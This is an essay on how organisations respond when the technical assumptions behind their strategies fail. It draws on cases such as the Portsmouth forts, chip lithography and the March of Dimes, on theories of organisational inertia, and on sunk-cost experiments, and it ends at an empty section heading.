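# Do Strategies Survive When Their Technical Assumptions Become Obsolete?

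## What it means for a strategy to outlive its technical assumptions

Armies, companies, governments and research laboratories make plans that depend on beliefs about technology, such as how far a gun can fire, how small a circuit can become, or what a computer program will be able to do in ten years. Some of these beliefs are wrong from the start, and others become wrong later. When a belief turns out to be wrong, an organisation may drop its plan, carry on as before, look for other means to the same end, or find a new reason for what it was already doing. Scholars of strategy, management and public policy have studied these responses for decades, mostly in older industries and the armed forces. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choices, having published plans for making their systems safe while the systems kept changing.

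The forts above Portsmouth, on the south coast of England, are an example. Around 1860 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, set up a Royal Commission on the country's defences, which recommended works costing £10.3 million, including £2.8 million for Portsmouth, according to Emsworth Museum. The fear, as the Royal Armouries' *History of Fort Nelson* explains, was that a French army would land elsewhere on the coast, occupy Portsdown Hill and shell the naval dockyard from behind with new long-range guns. The forts were mostly finished by the late 1860s. Prussia then defeated France, and the threat of invasion disappeared. Military technology had also advanced so quickly that the forts were obsolete almost as soon as they were finished. The authorities could hardly admit this, so they maintained the forts, though they never supplied all the guns, and used the site for large military exercises,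 which townspeople came to watch with picnics.

### Aim, means and justification

Whether Palmerston's strategy survived depends on which part of it one looks at. A strategy consists of a stated aim, the means chosen to reach it, and a justification for expecting those means to work. Meiser (2024), in *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness*, likewise writes that a strategy should set out actions, goals, and why the actions would achieve the goals. He criticizes an older military formula, which defines strategy as the sum of ends, ways and means, because he thinks it turns strategy into an exercise in allocating resources. Hoffman (2020), in *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, would rather repair the formula than discard it, since strategies still have to be paid for. But he agrees that it omits the reasons for expecting the means to work, and argues that policymakers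 too often leave their beliefs about cause and effect implicit and untested.

Technical assumptions belong mostly to a strategy's justification, the neglected third part after its aim and means. At Portsmouth the aim was a safe dockyard and the means was a ring of forts. The justification included a belief that guns in fixed works of brick, masonry and earth could keep a modern army off the hill. If that belief had become false in 1865, nothing visible would have changed, because the dockyard would still have needed protecting and the builders would still have been at work.

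*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), written for the US Army at RAND, an American research institution, defines an assumption as any assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or current operations. A technical assumption is then an assertion about what a technology can do or how it will develop. Most assumptions can fail without much consequence, so the report proposes that planners suppose an assumption is false and ask whether the plan would have to change significantly. One draft Army doctrine examined in the report assumed that American soldiers would fight alongside the forces of other nations and that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective. If the soldiers fought alone in some conflict, the Army would operate much as before, but if the weapons were ineffective, the doctrine would be in serious trouble. Dewar's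 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls assumptions like the one about weapons load-bearing. It recommends pairing the shakier ones with signposts, observable events chosen in advance that warn of an assumption's failure.

In the Army exercise, the researchers and the doctrine's writers agreed on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the examples that Dewar and colleagues printed, only the implicit ones were arguably load-bearing. One exercise on one draft doctrine is weak evidence about plans in general, but there is reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, because people seldom write down what everyone around them already believes. Dewar describes how success makes this worse. When a plan works, its original assumptions become part of standard procedure and office culture, and eventually nobody can challenge them because nobody remembers that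 they were assumptions.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the army had concluded in 1870, with France still a threat, that the forts could no longer stop an attacker with modern artillery. It would have had four broad options.

- **Aim and means both kept.** The army goes on manning the forts to protect the dockyard, for the reasons it gave in 1860.
- **Aim kept and means replaced.** The dockyard still needs protection, and mobile troops or a stronger fleet now provide it.
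- **Means kept and justification replaced.** The forts stay, but for a new reason, such as their value for training volunteers.
- **Aim and means both dropped.** The army abandons the forts and stops planning for an attack from inland.

Real cases fit these categories imperfectly. The Portsmouth forts nominally kept both their aim and their means, but soldiers used them for exercises, which looks more like an old means with a new justification. The classification also depends on how broadly one words the aim. "Keep enemy guns off Portsdown Hill" could become pointless within a decade, whereas "keep Britain secure" could survive any technical change. A finding that an organisation kept its aim therefore means little unless the aim was specific enough for the organisation to have given it up.

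"Survival" is also ambiguous about which part of a strategy survives. The founding document may stay in force after the budget has gone. A team can outlast its original task by taking on another, and a method can pass to people who never shared its original aim. The Army doctrine that Dewar and colleagues studied had been renamed and was under further revision by the time they published, so it was unclear whether it was still the same doctrine. Political scientists met this problem when they studied how governments end things. *Does Governmental Termination Exist?* builds on a classification by the public policy scholar Peter deLeon, which distinguishes between ending a government function, an organisation, a policy and a programme. The paper also defends a distinction between termination, in which something stops, and succession, in which something else replaces it. Without such distinctions,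 two historians could study the same ministry and report opposite results because one followed the staff and the other followed the policy.

### Technical, political and commercial failure

A plan rests on political and commercial assumptions as well as technical ones. Political assumptions concern what governments, allies, enemies and voters will want or allow. The Army's planners were sometimes told to assume that NATO would still exist in 20 years. On Hoffman's reading, American containment of the Soviet Union rested on the diplomat George Kennan's judgement that the Soviet system would decay from within, which no weapon could have made true or false. Commercial assumptions concern costs, customers, competitors and credit. Dewar imagines a manufacturer that responds to a cheaper rival by refitting its factories in a novel way, and doesn't notice that its plan now depends on interest rates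 staying stable for three years. If they didn't, the plan could ruin the company even if the new machines worked perfectly.

These kinds of failure are easy to confuse in hindsight because they tend to happen together. At Portsmouth, the technology and the French threat both changed within about ten years, and the Royal Armouries mention them together. It is hard to see how anyone could now measure their effects separately, because no attacker ever tested the walls.

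Politics may well matter more than technical failure, at least in government. DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, lists three rationales for ending public programmes (saving money, inefficiency and political ideology) and judges that ideology appears to be the most important. If he is right, the fact that a programme closed soon after its technology failed is weak evidence that the failure caused the closure. A new government may have disliked the programme all along. To identify the effect of the technical failure, we need to know whether the plan would have changed had the politics and the money stayed as they were, and the records often do not show this.

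### Staying too long and leaving too early

The usual lesson of stories about overtaken technology is that someone should have given up the old approach sooner. In an example from Dewar and colleagues, Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch, dismissed it as a curiosity, and lost their market to Japanese firms. One way people make this mistake is through what psychologists call escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course because of what one has already put into it.

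But people also give up on technologies that have plenty of life left. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, studied the machines that print circuits on silicon chips. In optical lithography, light passes through a patterned mask and projects the pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The size of the smallest feature that the machine can print follows a simple formula:

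resolution = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The smallest possible feature is k times the wavelength of the light, divided by the numerical aperture. Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k is a constant that depends on the lens and the chemical coating, among other things. In 1977 industry experts took k to be about 1, thought lenses could not go beyond a numerical aperture of about 0.167, and doubted that anyone could use light with a wavelength much below 0.24 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Those values give a smallest feature of about 1.44 micrometres. X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths, so the experts expected one or the other to take over before the end of the 1980s.

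The experts used a sound formula but put the wrong numbers into it. Lens makers later built lenses with far larger apertures, and better coatings and more skilful users brought k down to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in research settings. Even the supposed ceiling on lens size depended on what chipmakers needed. A larger lens keeps the image sharp over a shallower depth, and chipmakers in the early 1980s wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, which held the aperture near 0.17. As their manufacturing improved, they could manage with less depth. By 1994 the estimated limit was near 0.2 micrometres, about a seventh of the original figure. Optical machines still dominated the industry, although IBM alone had invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography.

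It does not follow that IBM was foolish, since a rich company might sensibly insure itself against a limit that could be real. What Henderson attacks is the certainty of the forecasts. They presented a bundle of guesses about lenses, chemicals and customers as a fact of physics, and a belief of that kind can steer investment for years. The forecasts did not stop with her paper, either. Optics & Photonics News, in *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography*, recalls an expert who said in 2002 that, without some significant invention, optical methods would have to give way at the generation of chips known as 45-nanometre. The industry later crossed that line with optical machines. (The expert had at least stated a condition, which is more than the forecasters of 1977 seem to have done.)

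Persisting with a strategy after a technical assumption fails is a mistake only in some circumstances. An organisation has good reason to continue if the strategy did not depend on that assumption, if the evidence of failure is still weak, or if the means are worth keeping for other reasons that it can state and defend. It may also be right to wait when switching would be expensive and a short delay would not. Money already spent and reluctance to admit an error are bad reasons to continue. Outsiders can be unable to tell the good reasons from the bad for years. A new justification is especially hard to judge because it may be a real discovery about what the old means are good for, or an excuse. One sign is whether the organisation, starting afresh, would have chosen the same means for the new reason.

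### Terms used in AI strategies

The strategies of AI developers also contain technical assumptions, which are expressed in terms such as "frontier model" and "compute." A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can hold that status one year and lose it the next. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

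A language model's training begins with pretraining, traditionally the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. Developers may then use reinforcement learning, in which they reward behaviour that scores well on some measure, such as correctly answering a mathematical problem. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People can read this reasoning, but it may not faithfully reflect the computation behind the answer.

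Developers also make promises about models that do not exist yet. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to add safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a defined level of dangerous ability, for example in helping someone make a biological weapon. This commitment assumes, among other things, that testers can tell when a model has reached the threshold. That is a technical assumption in the same sense as the Army's assumption about long-range weapons. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

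### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of organisations suggest why a strategy might persist and what to look for, but they cannot establish how often each reason operates, and several may explain the same case equally well. Experiments are better for identifying causes, because researchers can randomly assign people to different situations and compare their decisions. They are less realistic, however, since an hour with an imaginary budget is very different from twenty years inside a ministry. Statistical studies cover large numbers of real organisations, but they rely on what those organisations happened to record, and a spending figure seldom reveals the belief behind it.

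Planning methods are even harder to test. Dewar and colleagues concede that even following a plan over time cannot prove a method's worth unless a competing plan runs in parallel, and they rely instead on whether planners find the method useful. The published record of AI developers has dates and exact wording, so a reader can compare successive versions of a policy. But it contains only what companies chose to publish, and gives at best a partial view of budgets and private arguments. It also covers few organisations, all of which have an interest in appearing consistent.

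Case histories can follow a decision through years of argument better than any other kind of evidence. But the way authors choose cases can mislead them, even if they report every case accurately. Suppose the technology used by 200 firms is in decline. A hundred firms switch to something new, and each makes a profit of 10. The other hundred keep the old technology and hope it revives. Fifty of these make 40 each, while the other fifty lose 20 each and close. The average profit is 10 in both groups. A researcher who visits only firms still in business will find that those that stayed earn 40 and those that switched earn 10, and will conclude that staying is more profitable. A writer who collects famous collapses will find only firms that stayed and failed, and will conclude the opposite.

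Hindsight also distorts how people judge strategies. Denrell, a researcher quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), observes that people call a decision visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly, even though the behaviour may have been essentially the same and luck may have determined the outcome. Henderson similarly argues that if X-ray lithography machines had arrived on schedule, analysts could have used the resolution formula to explain optical lithography's decline, and the decline would have seemed to follow from physics.

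Good examples of deliberate endings are also scarce. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, found few for scholars of government to study, and attributed this to how unpleasant and politically difficult it is to terminate anything. A fairer sample would start from the technical change and cover every organisation that had relied on the old technology, including those that adapted quietly and those that were right not to change. Few case histories have been written that way, so the well-known failures can show how persistence goes wrong but not how often.

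## Theories of why organisations keep or abandon an overtaken strategy

Scholars have developed several theories of why organisations keep outdated strategies. Some organisations are unable to change, and others try to change without noticing which of their beliefs has failed. Members may want the organisation to continue regardless of what happens to its original purpose, and waiting is sometimes sensible. The theories make different predictions, so researchers with good records can sometimes tell which one fits a case.

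### Structural inertia

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman made the most general argument in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). They argue that people deal with permanent organisations, rather than hiring a group of individuals for each job, because organisations are reliable (the quality of their work varies little) and accountable (they can explain how they used their resources). Customers and backers desert organisations that lack these qualities, so the reliable ones survive. But to be reliable, an organisation has to do today roughly what it did yesterday. It does this through fixed routines and settled lines of authority, which also make it hard to change. An industry therefore fills with organisations that resist change, as a side effect of selection for reliability.

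Inertia in this sense depends on how quickly an organisation's surroundings change. A firm that needs four years to reorganise is inert if each technology in its trade lasts two years, but flexible if each lasts 20. Hannan and Freeman also limit the claim to an organisation's core, which they define as its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and marketing strategy.

Hannan and Freeman expect inertia to grow with an organisation's age and size. They also predict that trying to change its core will raise the risk of closure, because the organisation gives up working routines before it has new ones and for a while is as fragile as a new firm. Acting sooner might therefore not always be better, since a reorganisation might kill a firm that could have lasted for years on its old technology. If they are right, industries adapt largely because new organisations replace old ones.

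Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, later formally proved part of the argument. In a closed population of organisations, which no newcomers enter, the median level of inertia rises over time. Selection favours inertia more strongly when organisations have intricate structures and when the connections between their parts are hard to see. The proof assumes a closed population, but real industries admit newcomers, who may well bring the new technology with them. The theory concerns what usually happens, so it allows for exceptions such as Intel, which moved from memory chips to microprocessors.

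### Knowledge built into the organisation

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, argue that the way firms store knowledge can make them fall behind even when capable engineers are trying hard to keep up. Structural inertia doesn't explain these failures. Making a room fan, for example, takes component knowledge, such as how to build a good motor, and architectural knowledge of how the motor, blade and housing affect one another. Once an industry settles on a standard design, firms stop asking how the parts should fit together and concentrate on improving each part. The motor and blade designers meet every week, learn which information they can ignore, and turn first to solutions that worked before. The firm's architectural knowledge then consists largely of these habits, and nobody needs to state it.

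Then someone introduces a product that links much the same parts in a new way. For a maker of large ceiling fans, a portable fan would be such a product. The motor and blade designers go on talking to each other, possibly about the wrong things, and may not find out until a design fails. A larger change is easier to recognise. If customers were moving to central air conditioning, the company could hardly miss that it knew nothing about refrigerants. (Other scholars call changes of this kind competence-destroying, because they make a firm's existing skills useless.)

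Henderson and Clark describe a car manufacturer in the 1970s whose engineers used their normal methods to design an engine hood in a new steel that was thinner and lighter. In tests, the hood shook in time with the engine. The methods had always worked with ordinary steel, but nobody quite knew why. They had depended on a technical assumption that the engineers could not have written down.

The main evidence comes from makers of the machines that print circuits on chips. Henderson and Clark gathered costs and sales for every product-development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986, and interviewed more than a hundred people. The optical method, which outlasted many forecasts of its end, stayed basically the same over that period. But the design of the machines changed four times, and each time a new company took the lead. Cobilt sold the most machines of the first generation, and Canon,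 Perkin-Elmer, GCA and Nikon led the next four in turn. Each leader's share of its generation was between 44% and 78%.

Kasper Instruments shows how a market leader could lose its position. In 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which press a patterned mask against a silicon wafer while light shines through the mask. Contact can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer, so Kasper offered a machine that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer, a method called proximity alignment. Older machines used the mechanism that set this gap only while lining up the mask, so it had mattered little. In the new machine, it had to keep the gap exact and even throughout the exposure, which depended on how it connected to the rest of the machine. But Kasper modified the mechanism only slightly and treated the new machine as a routine addition to its range.

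Customers complained that Kasper's proximity aligner was inaccurate. Kasper blamed errors in processing the wafers, which had been the main source of trouble with its contact machines. When Canon brought out a much better proximity aligner, a team at Kasper judged it by the standards of contact machines and concluded that it was a copy of Kasper's own. The team missed Canon's main advance, a redesigned gap mechanism, because they did not think that part was important. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

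Kasper relied on the assumption that its gap mechanism was good enough. This had been true for years, which is probably why nobody thought to check it. Nearly half the aligners Kasper sold from 1974 onwards had the proximity feature, but customers rarely used it. Judged by those sales alone, Kasper would seem to have kept its aim and replaced its means. In nearly every generation, the established leader invested heavily in the next type of machine, so a historian who looked only at spending would conclude that these firms had adapted.

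Recognising the problem was not always enough. GCA also dismissed Nikon's machine as a copy at first, and it still struggled after it understood the threat. It had grouped its engineers by component, so few people had the job of working out how the machine's parts interacted.

The study shows convincingly how this kind of failure can happen, but it is weaker evidence of how often it does. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples. They also acknowledge that Kasper's trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and rapid turnover among its top managers, contributed to its decline. Many interviewees recalled events from ten or more years earlier, although the researchers checked their accounts against company records where they could and sent draft histories back for correction.

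### Beliefs about how money is made

Managers may reject a new technology even when their company's engineers have mastered it. Prahalad and Bettis (1986) argue in *The Dominant Logic* that senior managers share a view of their business and use it to decide where money should go. They form this view from what earned profits in the past, and continued success reinforces it. They then judge new proposals by how well they fit this view.

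A company might sell printers cheaply and make its profit on ink. If its engineers invent a printer that needs hardly any ink, managers who believe the money is in ink will see no profit in it, and they may refuse to sell it or insist on a version that uses more. Business scholars usually cite Polaroid, which made its money from instant film, as an example of this. Disruption theory also predicts that established firms will neglect some new technologies, but because their best customers do not want them.

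Failures caused by these beliefs look different from the failure at Kasper. A company whose problem is architectural knowledge tries to make the new product and makes it badly, while one held back by its managers' beliefs about profit may have an excellent prototype that it refuses to sell, or sells at the wrong price to the wrong people. Managers with these beliefs should also be quick to accept a new technology that earns money in the old way, even if the engineering is difficult.

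A firmly held belief can also be correct. If the printer company really would lose money on the new machine, as it might, its managers would be right to reject it. Inferring from a company's bankruptcy that its managers were trapped in old ideas makes the theory impossible to refute. A fair test needs records of what the managers believed before the outcome was known, and evidence that they ignored information that should have changed their minds. Henderson and Clark report that researchers have often found organisations forcing bad news into familiar patterns. This is the right kind of evidence, but it concerns threats in general rather than beliefs about profit.

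### New causes for old organisations

A charity that exists to fight one disease cannot fall back on making money when that disease declines, as a business usually can. The sociologist David Sills studied this problem in *The Volunteers* (1957), a book about the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. By 1954, according to PBS's *Polio Crusade*, it was the leading American health charity and received nearly half of all donations to such causes, although several other diseases threatened more people.

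The success of the March of Dimes soon undermined its reason for existing. By its own account, it had paid for 17 years of research towards a polio vaccine. The Lasker Foundation's *Basil O'Connor* reports that annual polio cases in the United States fell from an average of 38,700 in 1950–54 to 5,500 in 1957, after Jonas Salk's vaccine came into use. The March of Dimes then had to decide what to do with thousands of devoted volunteers whose job was largely done, a question that e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* takes from Sills's book.

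Sills used the term "succession of goals" for an organisation taking up a new aim after achieving its old one. The staff, local branches, loyal donors and well-known name it built up in pursuing the first aim remain, and the people involved would like to keep their jobs, friendships and habits. Leaders therefore look for another purpose that the same resources can serve and that their supporters will accept. The theory predicts that the new aim will resemble the old one, and that organisations with adaptable resources will survive more often than those built for a single task.

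The foundation's history fits the theory. In 1958, a year after Sills's book appeared, it dropped "for Infantile Paralysis" from its name and adopted a wider health programme. *Tells Of New Fields For The National Foundation Work*, a local newspaper report, describes how volunteer leaders in Utah watched the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, outline the new objectives by closed-circuit television, and reports that one county chairman came home excited about them. *Beverly Sills Leads Volunteers in March of Dimes Mothers March* describes volunteers still going door to door years later, now to raise money to fight birth defects. In 1979 the foundation took the name of its fund-raising campaign, the March of Dimes.

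The foundation kept its means and replaced the justification for them. The new cause may not have been just an excuse. Research into birth defects needs money as much as polio research did, and a national network of small donors is a reasonable way to raise it, so someone starting afresh might have chosen similar means. But they might also have chosen heart disease or cancer. The foundation's existing strengths probably influenced its choice of cause, as the theory predicts, which can be respectable if the cause is a good one. However, this is only one case, and the charity survived.

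### Civilians and officers

Armed forces may go decades without a major war, so they can keep an outdated way of fighting for a long time before anything exposes it. Two political scientists disagree about who makes them change. Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) examines Britain, France and Germany between the world wars and argues that armed forces, like other bureaucracies, want money, independence and predictable work. An established doctrine, or agreed way of fighting, gives them predictability, a point the Niskanen Center also draws from his later writing. New doctrine threatens that predictability and may threaten the standing of officers who made their careers under the old one, so he expects armed forces to mostly keep their existing doctrine if left alone.

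Posen argues that militaries change when a growing foreign threat makes civilian leaders afraid of defeat. The civilians start examining military plans they had left to the generals and force the services to adopt something new. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Innovation* (2005) give Britain's integrated air defence as an example. According to the notes, officers on this account resist change but already have suppressed ideas of their own, so civilians may be choosing among plans that officers have worked out.

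Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), is more optimistic about the officers. He argues that armed forces can respond to a changed international situation without civilians forcing them to. In his account, respected senior officers conclude that war is changing and develop a new theory of how to win. They turn it into specific tasks that units can practise and, most importantly, create a promotion path for younger officers who specialise in those tasks. This path lets ambitious officers take up the new way of fighting without giving up their careers, and some of them eventually become admirals and generals who believe in it.

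This takes a long time. USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014), which discusses an earlier essay by Rosen, notes that institutional change in the services takes generations, however fast technology changes. Posen's mechanism could work much faster, because a frightened government can replace a commander or redirect a budget within months.

Posen and Rosen both think foreign threats matter, so the order of events can distinguish their theories but the presence of a threat cannot. If Posen is right, a service should keep its old doctrine until civilians intervene. If Rosen is right, changes in who gets promoted should come years before the new doctrine takes over, and a minister's order should achieve little unless officers can advance their careers by following it. Writers in Posen's tradition also expect a recent failure, such as a defeat, to encourage innovation,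 whereas Rosen considers failure neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

*Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), a RAND study for the US Army, compared these ideas using Israel's armed forces from 1948 to 1982, the North Vietnamese army from 1965 to 1970, and the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay in the 1930s. Its summary favours Rosen on the internal conditions for change. It lists senior champions of new ideas and career paths open to reformers, includes recent failure only as a possible addition, and does not mention civilian intervention. It also lists serious outside threats as a reason to innovate, which fits both theories. But the researchers chose three successful innovations, so they could not check whether armies that failed to innovate also had champions and open career paths.

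The MIT notes suggest that the two accounts may also apply to different periods. They describe a third theory, associated with Harvey Sapolsky and Owen Cote, in which competition between the services drives change. A navy that fears losing its budget to the air force may take risks on a new missile that it would otherwise have avoided.

### When waiting is rational

Keeping an overtaken strategy can be good judgement, although most of these theories treat it as a failure of some kind. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, shows why. If a company can never recover the money it spends on switching to a new technology, nobody yet knows how well the technology will do, and the company can still switch later, then waiting gives it a chance to learn more before it commits. The value of that chance, which economists call option value, is lost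 by switching now and is therefore part of the cost of switching.

A simple rule would be to invest whenever a project is worth more than it costs. In Dixit and Pindyck's basic model, the company should wait until

value of the project ≥ cost × β ÷ (β − 1)

where β is a number greater than 1 that gets smaller as uncertainty grows. Take an interest rate of 4% a year, and suppose that each year of delay sacrifices income equal to 4% of the project's value. If that value typically fluctuates by 20% a year, β is 2, and the project must be worth twice its cost before the company should go ahead. If the fluctuations are 40%, it must be worth about 3.7 times its cost. The model assumes that no competitor can take the opportunity in the meantime, so it overstates the case for patience in a race.

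A constructed example shows how this applies to a weakening technology. A company makes an instrument using an old method, and a new method may replace it. Switching costs £30 million, which the company cannot get back, and it cannot return to the old method afterwards. If the new method succeeds, it will bring in £120 million if the company switches now, or £90 million if it switches in a year, because rivals will have taken some customers. Staying with the old method would bring in only £10 million. If the new method disappoints, it will bring in £40 million and the old one £70 million. In a year everyone will know whether the new method has succeeded. The table shows the results in millions of pounds, after the cost of switching and ignoring interest.

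| Decision | New method succeeds | New method disappoints | Average if the chances are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch now | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Never switch | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| Wait a year, then choose | 60 | 70 | 65 |

At even odds, switching now is better than never switching, so a manager who considers only those two choices will switch. Waiting is better than either. Let p be the probability that the new method succeeds. Switching now is worth 90p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 80p, and waiting is worth 60p + 70(1 − p), or 70 − 10p. The two are equal when p is two-thirds, so the company should stay with the old method for another year if p is lower and switch at once if p is higher. A manager who ignored the option to wait would switch as soon as p passed about 43%, the point at which switching now becomes better than never switching.

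If a year's delay cut the income from a successful new method to £50 million instead of £90 million, the company should switch once p passed about 46%. If the year would bring no new information, waiting would have no advantage, so the threshold would return to 43%. If the company could recover its £30 million and go back to the old method, it should switch immediately and see whether the new one worked.

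The calculation does not depend on how much the company spent on its old factory. A manager who stays because of that spending is showing escalation of commitment, even if staying happens to be correct. For the first year, an outsider cannot distinguish this manager from one who is waiting for information. The difference should appear when the news arrives, because the manager who was waiting will act on it. Waiting is therefore a much better reason to stay when the manager has named a signpost and a date for it.

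### The outcomes that each theory predicts

The table below is an interpretation, because the theorists did not use the four outcomes introduced earlier. Few of the theories give much reason to expect an organisation to drop both its aim and its means, which fits deLeon's observation that deliberate endings are rare in government. Where several theories predict the same outcome, only the conditions in the last column distinguish them.

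| Theory | Predicted outcome | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Structural inertia (Hannan and Freeman) | Aim and means both kept | The organisation is old, large or intricate, and its surroundings change faster than it can reorganise. |
| Architectural knowledge (Henderson and Clark) | Aim kept and means replaced, but the new means work badly | Familiar parts now fit together in a new way, and the firm relies on its old habits. |
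| Managers' beliefs about profit (Prahalad and Bettis) | Aim and means both kept | The new technology would earn money in an unfamiliar way. |
| | Aim kept and means replaced | The new technology earns money in the familiar way. |
| Goal succession (Sills) | Means kept and justification replaced | The old aim is achieved or pointless, the organisation's resources suit another cause, and its supporters accept the change. |
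| | Aim and means both dropped | The resources suit no other cause, or supporters leave. |
| Civilian intervention (Posen) | Aim and means both kept | Civilians leave military plans to the officers. |
| | Aim kept and means replaced | A foreign threat or a recent defeat leads civilians to intervene. |
| Promotion paths (Rosen) | Aim kept and means replaced, over about a generation | Senior officers back a new way of fighting and promote those who practise it. |
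| | Aim and means both kept | Younger officers cannot build careers on the new way of fighting. |
| Option value (Dixit and Pindyck) | Aim and means both kept, for now | Switching is costly to reverse, useful information is on its way, and delay is cheap. |
| | Aim kept and means replaced | The new technology has become likely enough to succeed, or delay has become expensive. |

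## Experiments and statistical studies of persistence

Experimenters can control how much each subject has already spent and what each one knows, which lets them distinguish people who are waiting for information from people who cannot bear to admit a mistake. Industry records show how often established firms fell behind when a technology changed, but they seldom reveal the firms' motives.

### Responsibility for a failing division

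Research on escalation of commitment began with the organisational psychologist Barry Staw. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), he had 240 business students play an executive at a company with falling earnings. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million for research and development. Others read that someone else had chosen. The students then saw results for the next five years. Half learned that the chosen division had recovered while the other got worse, and half learned the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the divisions however they liked.

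Students who had picked a division themselves gave it more money when it did badly. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that they gave it 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) after bad results and 46.0% (about $9 million) after good ones. The tendency was weaker among students who had inherited someone else's choice. Staw attributed it to self-justification, in which people put more into a failing decision because its eventual success would prove them right.

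The experiment can show that responsibility for the first choice changed the students' decision. It should not have, because the two divisions' prospects were the same whoever had made that choice. But the result does not show that the students decided badly. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a sensible investor would compare the returns each division could earn on the next dollar, which the students did not have the information to do. A struggling division might need the money more, and five years may be a short time to judge research.

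### An aircraft that a rival had already beaten

A better-known experiment, reported in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985), comes closer to the problem of overtaken technology. Students were asked to imagine that they ran an airline company that was spending $10 million to develop an aircraft invisible to conventional radar. When the project was 90% complete, another firm started selling an aircraft that radar could not detect either, and which was much faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10% of the money to finish its own aircraft.

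Another 60 students read about the same rival aircraft, but their company had not started work, and an employee proposed spending its last $1 million of research funds on a radar-proof aircraft. Only ten were in favour. Economists call money that cannot be recovered a sunk cost, and the usual rule is to ignore it because no later decision can bring it back. By that rule, the $9 million already spent should not have raised support from 17% to 85%.

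However, the first group would get a $10 million aircraft for $1 million, while the second would get whatever $1 million could buy. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and asked another 60 students about a new project costing $10 million. Again, ten said yes, but these students had to spend ten times as much as the first group to get their aircraft. No version of the question held both the remaining cost and the quality of the aircraft constant, and a low remaining cost is a good reason to finish a project.

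Another pair of groups estimated the aircraft's chance of financial success, which averaged 41% in the group that had already spent the money and 34% in the group that had not. If the chance is 41% and a failure would recover nothing, the last $1 million is worth spending if a successful aircraft would bring in more than about $2.4 million. The students were not told how much it would bring in. It seems unlikely that most of the 41 students reasoned this way about a product that was worse than its rival in every respect described, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

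Both groups had the same facts about the rival, so the gap between their estimates suggests that the spending itself made people more optimistic. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led people to continue or resulted from their decision to do so. Either way, an organisation that has invested heavily in a technology may sincerely believe that the technology still has a future, and its forecasts are then poor evidence that it does.

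Students were only slightly less influenced by sunk costs when they judged a company's decision as outsiders. Of 58 students, 37 still thought the company should finish the aircraft, while only two of 37 thought it should start one. Training in economics made no difference in a simpler problem, in which students had paid $100 for a ski trip and $50 for a better one on the same weekend. About a third chose the $100 trip, whether they had never taken an economics course, had taken one, or were taking one that had covered sunk costs that term.

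The ski question may hardly measure sunk costs. In one version, students had won the choice of trips on the radio and paid nothing, yet 44 of 86 still took the $100 trip, compared with 33 of 61 in the original experiment. Arkes and Blumer treat this as a sign that it may not matter much whose money is at stake. It could also mean that many people assume an expensive trip must be better, even after being told that they would prefer the other one.

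They also ran a field experiment at a university theatre, where they randomly charged buyers of season tickets the full price of $15 or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. During the first five plays, the 18 people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets each, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. In the second half of the season, the groups did not differ significantly. The samples were small and the statistical tests lenient, but the buyers were spending real money. The fading of the effect suggests that past spending may influence people less as time passes.

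### Why past spending might matter

One explanation comes from prospect theory, an account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the pain of a loss equals the square root of its size in millions of dollars. Someone with no earlier losses who loses $1 million then feels one unit of pain. For someone already $9 million down, losing another million raises the pain from 3 to about 3.16, an increase less than a sixth as large. Losing another million therefore seems to matter little, while a success would bring a large relief.

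Arkes and Blumer thought people also had a more ordinary motive, which is that stopping means admitting they wasted the money. Later work supports this only in part. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three studies that Arkes published in 1996 and replicated the results of two. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports that people were more likely to persist after investing effort even when stopping would waste nothing. They were also more likely to persist when a partner had put in the effort, and when they believed the partner could see their decision. If that holds up, a new chief executive may feel bound by a predecessor's project even with nothing of their own to justify.

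### Attempts to repeat the results

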